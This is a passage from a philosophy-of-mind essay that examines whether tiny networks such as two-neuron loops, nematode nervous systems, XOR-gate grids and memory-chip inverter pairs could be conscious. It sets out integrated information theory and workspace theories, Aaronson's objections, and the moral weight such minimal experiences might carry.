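Schwitzgebel also points out that the United States gathers information, represents its surroundings and responds to threats. A materialist who thinks that rabbits and oddly built aliens could be conscious will have trouble explaining why the United States isn't. Schwitzgebel doesn't conclude that it is, but he regards the possibility as open. People who believe in immaterial souls also reach counterintuitive conclusions. Descartes denied that animals have any sensory experience, and Thomas Reid, who was famous for defending common sense, thought that vegetables have souls.

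If Schwitzgebel is right, we can't reject a theory only because it implies that two neurons are conscious, since rival theories will also have strange implications. For example, a theorist could avoid the conclusion that thermostats are conscious by requiring something close to human thought, but end up having to deny that rabbits are conscious.

His argument rests on the theories philosophers have produced so far, so someone might still produce one without strange consequences. He also doesn't think all strange views are equally good. The view that people have immaterial souls for exactly seventeen minutes, starting on their eighteenth birthday, deserves almost no credence. So if a theory implies that a pair of neurons is conscious, that can still count against it, but one has to compare this with what the alternatives imply before rejecting the theory.

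### Removing one neuron at a time

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and losing one doesn't make a person unconscious. If losing one more neuron never ends consciousness, then a person who lost her neurons one by one would still be conscious with two left.

In reality she would die long before that, so the argument needs a chain of nervous systems that all work. Suppose that at each step a surgeon removes one neuron and rewires a few others. The chain passes through brains like a chicken's, with 220 million neurons, and a honeybee's, with about a million. It then reaches the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302, and finally a pair of neurons. No surgeon could do this, but evolution has done something similar in the other direction. Humans and bees share an ancestor that lived over half a billion years ago, and in the line of parents and children from that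 ancestor to us, no child's nervous system was very different from its parents'.

One way to stop the argument is to posit a sharp cut-off, where a system of N neurons feels something and the next one in the chain feels nothing. This isn't absurd, since a ball of uranium also stops sustaining a chain reaction below a particular mass. Premise 3 is then true if the cut-off is above ten neurons, but that has to be shown. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* reports that one biological theory puts the limit somewhere between the worm, which has 140 neurons in its brain, and arthropods such as insects. Ten neurons would be well below that, but the limit depends on how the theory classifies worms and insects, and supporters of a rival theory can reject that classification.

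**A vague boundary** suits premise 3 best. Baldness has clear cases but no sharp line, and consciousness could be similar, with two neurons as a clear case of its absence. But then there is no definite fact about whether some systems in the middle feel anything. Schwitzgebel includes "somewhere in-between" among the possible answers to whether a frog is conscious, but it is hard to imagine what that would be like. A very dim ache is still an ache, so a dim experience isn't a borderline case of having one. And even if the boundary is vague, it doesn't follow that two neurons clearly lack consciousness.

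Consciousness might instead come in degrees. Tononi and Koch (2015) hold that it does, and that it can occur in some very simple systems. People seem to pass gradually from coma or anaesthesia through drowsiness to being fully awake, and anaesthetists use an index of brain activity to measure how deeply a patient is anaesthetised. Doerig and colleagues warn that it is unclear how accurate this impression of gradual change is.

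Even if consciousness comes in degrees, premise 3 could be true or false, because the simplest systems might have no consciousness or a tiny amount. If they have a tiny amount, premise 3 is false but very nearly true, and nobody's intuition is fine enough to distinguish no experience from almost none. A critic could claim only that the network has *at most* a tiny amount of consciousness. That would still count against a theory on which anything that broadcasts is as conscious as a person, but not against one on which two neurons have almost no consciousness.

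### Worms and insects

Scientists increasingly take the possibility of insect consciousness seriously. In the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a group of scientists and philosophers stated that there is at least a realistic possibility that insects are conscious. Not long ago, many people would probably have called a fly clearly unconscious, so judgements about small nervous systems can change.

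The worm's case is more controversial. *The Conscious Nematode* (Diego Becerra, Andrea Calixto and Patricio Orio, 2023) explores whether it has a minimal form of consciousness. The philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks that the behaviour of worms, like that of bees and octopuses, justifies at least the hypothesis that they are conscious. Closer To Truth's *Consciousness Without Complex Brains* quotes her as saying that these animals move away from painful stimuli, learn where to find nutrients and seek out what they need to reproduce.

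Andrews also assessed *C. elegans* using a set of pain markers that other researchers had applied to octopuses and crabs. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, those researchers had found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs. In *New paper in Mind & Language*, Andrews argues that the method can raise our confidence that worms are conscious too, which leaves three options: accept that they are, reject those particular markers, or stop using markers to find out which animals are conscious.

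According to a reader's comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post about *The Conscious Nematode*, the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine thinks that the nematode *C. elegans* meets many of the current criteria for consciousness but plausibly isn't conscious, and she uses this to criticise the criteria. This is the small network argument applied to 302 neurons instead of two. It is less convincing at that size, because some people conclude from the same criteria that the worm is conscious.

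Andrews's own position raises a problem for premise 3. She thinks nobody can tell which animals are conscious without a secure theory of consciousness. But critics want to use a judgment about whether two neurons are conscious to evaluate theories. If we need the right theory before we can classify small systems, we can't use those systems to find it. Critics could reply that two neurons are a much clearer case than a worm, but they would need a reason for thinking so that doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness.

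The same problem affects the worm's usefulness in research. Asimov Press' *What It's Like To Be A Worm* describes *C. elegans* as an ideal test case for theories because researchers have mapped its entire nervous system. The map can show whether the worm has recurrence or broadcasting, but researchers would also have to know whether the worm has experiences to test whether either is sufficient for consciousness.

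*Soil nematode welfare isn't as crazy as you might think* argues that anyone who gives physicalism a reasonable chance of being true should also think there is a substantial chance that soil nematodes are at least slightly conscious. This matters because there may be more than 10²⁰ of them, so their total welfare could exceed that of all other animals combined, even if each has only slight experience.

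### Circuits in our own heads

We don't notice any experience in the many small loops in our own brains, but this may not be evidence that small networks lack consciousness.

Aaronson explains the problem with this using a much larger structure, the cerebellum. It has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Tononi counts this as support for his theory, which predicts that the cerebellum is poor at integrating information. But Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious. It might have a rich experience of its own, separate from the person's, which surgeons would destroy without anyone noticing. Aaronson doesn't believe this, but he objects that Tononi relies on common sense about the cerebellum after telling his critics not to rely on it about a grid of logic gates.

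The same is true of a loop of two neurons. If it had an experience of its own, the person couldn't access or report it, just as she can't feel her neighbour's headache. She would therefore notice no difference between a loop that had an experience and one that didn't.

Her report would still be good evidence against a theory that implied every recurrent loop in her brain contributes to *her* experience, because she never notices the activity of many of these loops. A theorist can avoid this objection by saying that the loops have separate experiences, but then has to explain how many conscious parts a brain contains. But when researchers call the processing of a masked arrow unconscious, they mean only that the person pressing the buttons doesn't experience it. They can't tell from the experiment whether anything else in her head does.

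## Accepting that small networks are conscious

A theorist can also reject premise 3 and say that the six-unit workspace is conscious because it broadcasts, or that two neurons in a loop are conscious because they are recurrent. Her theory then needs no minimum size, background conditions or restriction to humans. It need not be panpsychist, though critics usually say it is, because a theory can imply that some tiny networks have experiences without implying that rocks do.

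### Is this panpsychism?

According to Doerig and colleagues, anyone who accepts that small networks are conscious is committed to a form of panpsychism, on which all or most systems in the universe are conscious to some degree. That runs together four claims:

1. Everything is conscious.
2. Every system that processes information is conscious.
3. Every system with a certain structure is conscious, however small it is.
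4. Consciousness comes in degrees, and the lowest degrees are close to nothing.

A workspace theorist who accepts that the six-unit network is conscious needs only the claim about structure. On her theory, a rock isn't conscious because it contains no signals that compete for a limited store and no specialised processes that receive the winner. A device that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit processes information, but it has no workspace either. She doesn't need degrees of consciousness, because she could hold that the network is simply conscious, but only ever of a light on the left or right.

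The claim about structure applies to far more things if the structure is very common. If recurrence only means that two things affect each other, a rock contains an enormous number of recurrent pairs, because its neighbouring atoms push on each other. A recurrent processing theorist could answer that atoms don't send signals, but would then have to say what a signal is without mentioning neurons.

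### Lamme and Chalmers

Herzog and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Lamme as an example of the view that every small network has some "almost vanishing" consciousness. Such a small amount is easier to accept, but recurrence alone doesn't explain why it should be so small, since two neurons that excite each other are as recurrent as anything can be. Lamme would need the amount of consciousness to depend on something else that is lower in two neurons than in a visual cortex, such as the number of features that recurrent processing binds together.

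In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, David Chalmers tentatively suggested that there may be experience wherever there is information. A thermostat has three states that matter to what it does: one turns on the heating, one turns on the cooling, and one does nothing. Chalmers proposed that each might correspond to a very simple experience, without any thought or sense of self. He recognized that a rock also has states that carry information, because it expands and contracts with the temperature, and that there might then be experience everywhere. He thought it better to say that a rock contains conscious systems than that the rock is conscious.

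On Chalmers's view, a theory that links consciousness to information applies to almost everything, because almost everything has states that depend on something else. A theory that links consciousness to a particular structure can avoid this if it describes the structure precisely enough.

### Two units in integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's structure and comes in degrees. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) attribute a little experience to some very simple systems but none to heaps of sand or groups of people. They also say that a digital computer would experience almost nothing, even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. So on this theory, how conscious a small network is can depend on whether someone builds it out of wires or runs it as a program on a laptop. On most functionalist theories, this makes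 no difference.

The current version, 4.0, uses one number, φₛ, to determine which set of units forms a conscious system, and a second, Φ, to measure how much consciousness that system has. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) sets out the full procedure, which is fairly short for two units. Suppose that A and B each copy the other's present state with 90 per cent reliability, and that both are on.

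1. Work out what the present state does to the next one. Both units will stay on with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Averaged over all possible present states, the probability is only 0.25.
2. Measure the difference this makes. The formula is 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.25), or about 1.37. The logarithm measures how much more probable the present state makes the outcome, and multiplying by 0.81 lowers the result when the outcome is uncertain.
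3. Cut the connections between A and B by replacing their signals with random noise, and see how much of this is lost. Each unit is now on half the time, so the probability of both being on is 0.25 again, and the loss is the full 1.37.
4. Repeat this for the past, by asking how far the present state narrows down its possible causes, and keep the smaller number. Here the two are equal.
5. Try every way of cutting the system and use the cut that does the least damage for the number of connections it removes. Cutting only one connection loses 0.69, exactly half as much as cutting both, so the cuts tie. The rule for ties is to take the larger loss, so φₛ is 1.37.
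6. Compare the pair with every overlapping set of units. Neither unit has any effect on itself, so each scores zero alone. If no larger set does better, the pair is a conscious system.

To get Φ, one does a similar calculation for the subsets of units in the system and for the overlaps among their causes and effects, then adds up the results.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, apply the 4.0 measure to an imaginary universe of eight units. Two of the units are strongly connected to each other but very noisy, and each follows its inputs at most 55 per cent of the time. They form a conscious system with a φₛ of 0.06. Five other units form a second conscious system, with a φₛ of 0.12. A single unit that excites itself has the highest φₛ, 0.49, so on this theory one unit is enough for consciousness.

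In the six-unit workspace, S₁ and S₂ receive nothing from the other units, and R and M send nothing back, so cutting these four off in one direction loses nothing. The φₛ of the whole network is therefore zero. According to integrated information theory, at most W₁ and W₂ are conscious, together or separately, because they excite themselves and inhibit each other. A workspace theorist and an integrated information theorist might both say that the device has an experience, but they would disagree about where it is. The workspace theorist would say the device is conscious because it broadcasts to R and M, while the integrated information theorist would say R and M play no part in the experience.

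### Aaronson's grids

Tononi's integrated information theory implies that very simple things are slightly conscious. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), Scott Aaronson said that this would be fine. He objected that the theory makes some simple things far more conscious than people.

His example is a system that takes a list of numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and evaluates the polynomial at as many points as there are numbers. With two numbers, a and b, the polynomial is a + bx, and its values at 1 and 2 are a + b and a + 2b. Changing either number changes both results. The same is true of longer lists, so however one divides the system in two, each half depends on the other as much as possible. CD and DVD players use this kind of calculation to correct errors.

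Aaronson used an older definition of Φ, under which a slightly modified version of the system has a Φ equal to half the information in it. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, which he thought existing computers could manage, its Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain. Strangely, he modified the system by repeating half of the calculations, which made it *less* integrated. He needed to do this because every way of dividing the original system tied for the minimum, and the definition didn't specify which to use.

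Aaronson expected the same result from simple logic gates, each wired to only a few others. Tononi accepted this and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. (An XOR gate with two inputs is on when exactly one of them is on.) Aaronson calculates that the Φ of such a grid is roughly the square root of the number of gates, so a grid of a million gates would have a Φ of around 1,000. But the Φ of a single line of gates stays tiny however long the line is. This fits the view of Herzog and colleagues, who saw no reason why ten billion neurons in a line should be more capable of consciousness than three.

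Tononi argued that the idea of a conscious grid is less implausible than it sounds. When we stare at a blank wall, we are immediately aware of many places and their relative positions. In his view, something physical must account for all those relations, and a grid of connected elements has the right structure. Aaronson replied that even if seeing a wall feels like something, it doesn't follow that *being* a wall does. He added that we also see the order of the points along a rope, yet Tononi doesn't conclude that a line of gates is conscious.

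The wall argument is best taken as a claim about the brain. It gives some reason to think that a grid of neurons explains why our visual experience is spatial, but very little reason to think that the grid would have the experience by itself. Everyone who has had this experience also had the rest of a brain.

It is also unclear what having more consciousness would mean. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, notes that if a grid's Φ is ten times yours, the theory gives it ten times your "amount" of consciousness. Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* considers what that amount could be. It presumably isn't the number of experiences or their intensity, since nobody thinks the grid hears sounds ten times as loud.

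### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Opposition to the theory has grown since then. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. A group writing as IIT-Concerned renewed the criticism in a 2025 commentary, and Tononi and his colleagues replied. *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) adds large power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks to the list of awkward cases.

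Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, defend the theory's implications about grids but think its mathematics needs serious repair. They accept that the Φ of an inactive grid grows without limit as one adds gates, but they think a high Φ at one moment shouldn't count as a lot of consciousness. Because an inactive grid never changes, they suggest it would have one experience when first assembled and no further ones while it stayed inactive. That experience would be of an empty space, without even a sense of time. They propose to describe consciousness along several dimensions, such as average Φ, how much the contents vary, and how complex they are. An inactive grid would score high only on average Φ.

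This is a good answer for inactive grids, but Aaronson's original system doesn't have to be inactive. He points out that one can feed its results back in as the next list of numbers and repeat the calculation indefinitely. The contents would then keep changing, and the wiring is more complicated than a grid's. Barrett and colleagues would need a new argument to show that the resulting experience was still poor.

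Their criticism of the mathematics affects both sides. The theory requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. A photograph of a playground swing at its lowest point doesn't show which way the swing is moving, so you can't predict from it where the swing will be next. Describing a system in more detail often solves this problem, but the theory compares all levels of detail, and at some of them the present state is not enough, so the formulas have no definite answer. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Φ is not well defined for brains or other real systems, and that nobody has ever calculated it for one. The φₛ of 0.06 was calculated for two imaginary units with no smaller parts. So, strictly speaking, no one can yet say that a real grid has more Φ than a real brain.

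They also describe the theory's panpsychism more precisely than its critics usually do. Every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any moment, so these systems fill space without gaps or overlaps. Nearly all of them have almost no experience. Tononi and Koch's claim that a heap of sand isn't conscious is compatible with this, because the heap is not one of these systems. But the sand in it would belong to a great many tiny conscious systems, which is close to what Chalmers said about the rock.

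### A threshold that nobody can check

Anyone who accepts that some small networks are conscious has to say which ones, without any data to decide the question. Suppose a workspace theorist removes unit M from the six-unit network, so that the winning signal reaches one receiver instead of two. If this no longer counts as broadcasting, a single unit makes the difference between experience and none. If it does count, she has to say whether a workspace with no receivers is conscious too.

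Integrated information theory seems better off because its threshold is zero, which is less arbitrary than two or ten, but the choice of formula determines which systems score above zero. Doerig and colleagues point out that other measures fit Tononi's basic properties of experience equally well but give very different results. Aaronson asks why the formula keeps changing if those properties determine it.

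Experiments on people can't settle which formula is right. The perturbational complexity index works well in people, as the theory's supporters expected, but Barrett and colleagues call it a proxy for Φ rather than an approximation. Nobody can calculate how far such a proxy is from Φ, so its success in people can't confirm what the formula implies about two units. Aaronson (2019) notes in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* that there is no independent consciousness-meter to check the predictions against.

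### Billions of conscious parts

If a few neurons are enough for consciousness, a brain, which has billions of neurons, should contain an enormous number of conscious parts (the large network argument). The parts would also overlap. Ten neurons that are all connected to one another contain 45 pairs, 120 groups of three, and 1,013 groups of two or more. Each neuron belongs to 511 of those 1,013 groups.

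Yet a person seems to have one experience at a time. A theorist who says that only one of the parts is conscious needs a rule for picking it out. She could instead say that all of them are conscious and that the person is only one of them. Some researchers have given up the unity of consciousness for other reasons. Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki argued in 1997 that people perceive an object's colour and motion at slightly different times, in different parts of the brain, and so may have several consciousnesses at once. But this would give a person only a handful of consciousnesses, one for each kind of feature, rather than billions.

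If the parts have experiences of their own, the theorist also has to explain how these are related to the person's. In William James's classic illustration from 1890, twelve men are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. Each thinks of his word as hard as he can, but nobody is aware of the whole sentence. It is hard to see how small experiences could add up to one large one, and philosophers call this the combination problem.

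Doerig and colleagues treat the combination problem and the large network argument as the same problem, but a theorist could solve one without the other. A rule that picked out a single conscious system in the brain would answer the large network argument without explaining how small experiences combine. A complete account of how they combine, meanwhile, might still leave billions of combined experiences in the same head.

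### Joining two small systems

In 2007, Herzog and colleagues raised the problem with a much smaller example. Suppose somebody connects two three-neuron systems, each with its own consciousness. One consciousness might emerge, or the two might remain separate, as some researchers think happens in people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Or new groups of neurons might form across the two systems, each with a small consciousness of its own.

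Integrated information theory gives a definite answer because, under its exclusion rule, a set of units is conscious only if its φₛ is higher than that of every overlapping set. The answer therefore depends on how strongly the two systems are connected.

Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with two networks of four units. In the first, two strongly connected pairs are joined by weaker connections. The whole network has a φₛ of 0.15. By the same formulas, either pair alone has about 0.24, so there are two separate experiences. In the second network, the strongest connections run in a ring through all four units. The whole has a φₛ of 0.34, more than any smaller group in it, so there is one experience. Similarly, two systems of three neurons would remain separate while the connection between them was weak, but a single larger system would replace them if the connection became strong enough.

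This avoids the combination problem, because the smaller experiences stop instead of merging into the larger one, but it has odd consequences. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes a hypothetical workshop whose members talk to one another so intensely that the group's Φ exceeds that of any member. The group would become conscious, and its members would become unconscious zombies. Real conversations are presumably far too slow and carry far too little information for this to happen. The theory's supporters still have to accept that a person could lose consciousness because of a change outside her brain, even if everything inside it went on as before.

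The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this contradicts another of the theory's axioms, that an experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that the axiom makes an experience independent of anyone's point of view, but not of the matter around it. This removes the contradiction, but the view is still strange. They also concede that exclusion is the one axiom that isn't obvious when we examine our own experience.

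A workspace theorist can't simply borrow the exclusion rule, because her theory has no quantity to maximise. She could say that only the workspace with the most processes counts. A tiny workspace would then be conscious on its own but not inside a brain, and she would have to explain why.

### Two claims about the exclusion rule

Doerig and colleagues think the exclusion rule doesn't solve the large network argument. They say a system always has at least as much Φ as any of its parts. The stars in a galaxy affect one another through gravity, so the galaxy integrates information too. They conclude that, on some readings of the rule, only the universe as a whole is conscious.

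The current version of the theory doesn't work like this. In the universe of eight units, adding any of the other three to the group of five lowers its φₛ, because the added unit is only weakly connected to the group and cutting it off loses little. The eight units together are not conscious. Distant stars affect one another very weakly compared with what goes on inside each star, so a galaxy should have a low φₛ for the same reason, although nobody has calculated this. Under the theory, one applies the rule by finding the set with the highest φₛ anywhere, discarding every set that overlaps with it, and repeating the search among the remaining units.

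The 2020 paper also says that networks with loops always have a Φ above zero. In the current version of the theory, that depends on the network's state. Suppose two units form a loop in which A copies B, and B comes on only if A and B are both already on. When both are on, each stays on only if the other is on. When both are off, B will stay off whatever A does, so cutting the connection from A to B changes nothing, and φₛ is zero. A network with a φₛ above zero can also fail to be conscious if it overlaps with one that has a higher φₛ. Marshall and colleagues find several examples among their eight units.

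These corrections help the theory with the large network argument but not with the small one. Under the corrected theory, the neurons in a person's main conscious system don't also have billions of smaller experiences. But two units that copy each other are still conscious if nothing larger includes them, and so, presumably, are many small groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain.

### Whether tiny experiences matter

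If very small networks are conscious, they might matter morally. Such networks are common. Many computer chips store each bit of their fastest memory in a loop of two inverters, each of which keeps the other in the opposite state. If every recurrent pair is conscious, 32 megabytes of this memory contain about 268 million conscious pairs.

Brian Tomasik argued in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) that even the simple programs of the time that learned from rewards had very small but nonzero ethical importance. He thought this especially plausible if sentience comes in degrees, but argued that even someone who thinks sentience is all-or-nothing should allow some chance that such programs are sentient.

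In *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), the philosopher Jeff Sebo considers very large populations of insects, microbes and AI systems. If each individual has even a little welfare, a large enough number of them could have more in total than all humans. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, might then have to put them first. Sebo thinks utilitarians should take this implication seriously and not treat it as an obvious refutation of their view.

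Suppose each pair of inverters in the memory chips has a one-in-a-million chance of being conscious, and that its experience would matter a millionth as much as a person's. The pairs in one chip would then count for about 0.0003 of a person, which seems safe to ignore, but ten billion such chips would count for 2.7 million people. Both one-in-a-million figures are invented. Making each a thousand times smaller would reduce the total to about three people, and nobody has evidence for choosing one set of figures over the other.

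Barrett and colleagues suggest reserving the word "consciousness" for systems whose experience is at least minimally comparable to that of an awake human adult, and calling the rest "proto-consciousness". They think this could ease the worry about giving moral status to too many things. Changing the word can't do that by itself, because if a pair of inverters could suffer, its suffering would matter whatever we called it. A better reason not to worry is that an experience may be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. An empty visual field, for instance, doesn't seem good or bad for anyone. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that integrated information theory can capture the capacity for suffering. If they are right, a value of φₛ wouldn't show whether a pair had any welfare.

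Someone convinced that pairs of inverters had welfare still wouldn't know how to help them. Each pair has two stable states, one for each value of the bit, and there is no obvious reason why storing a 1 should feel better than storing a 0.
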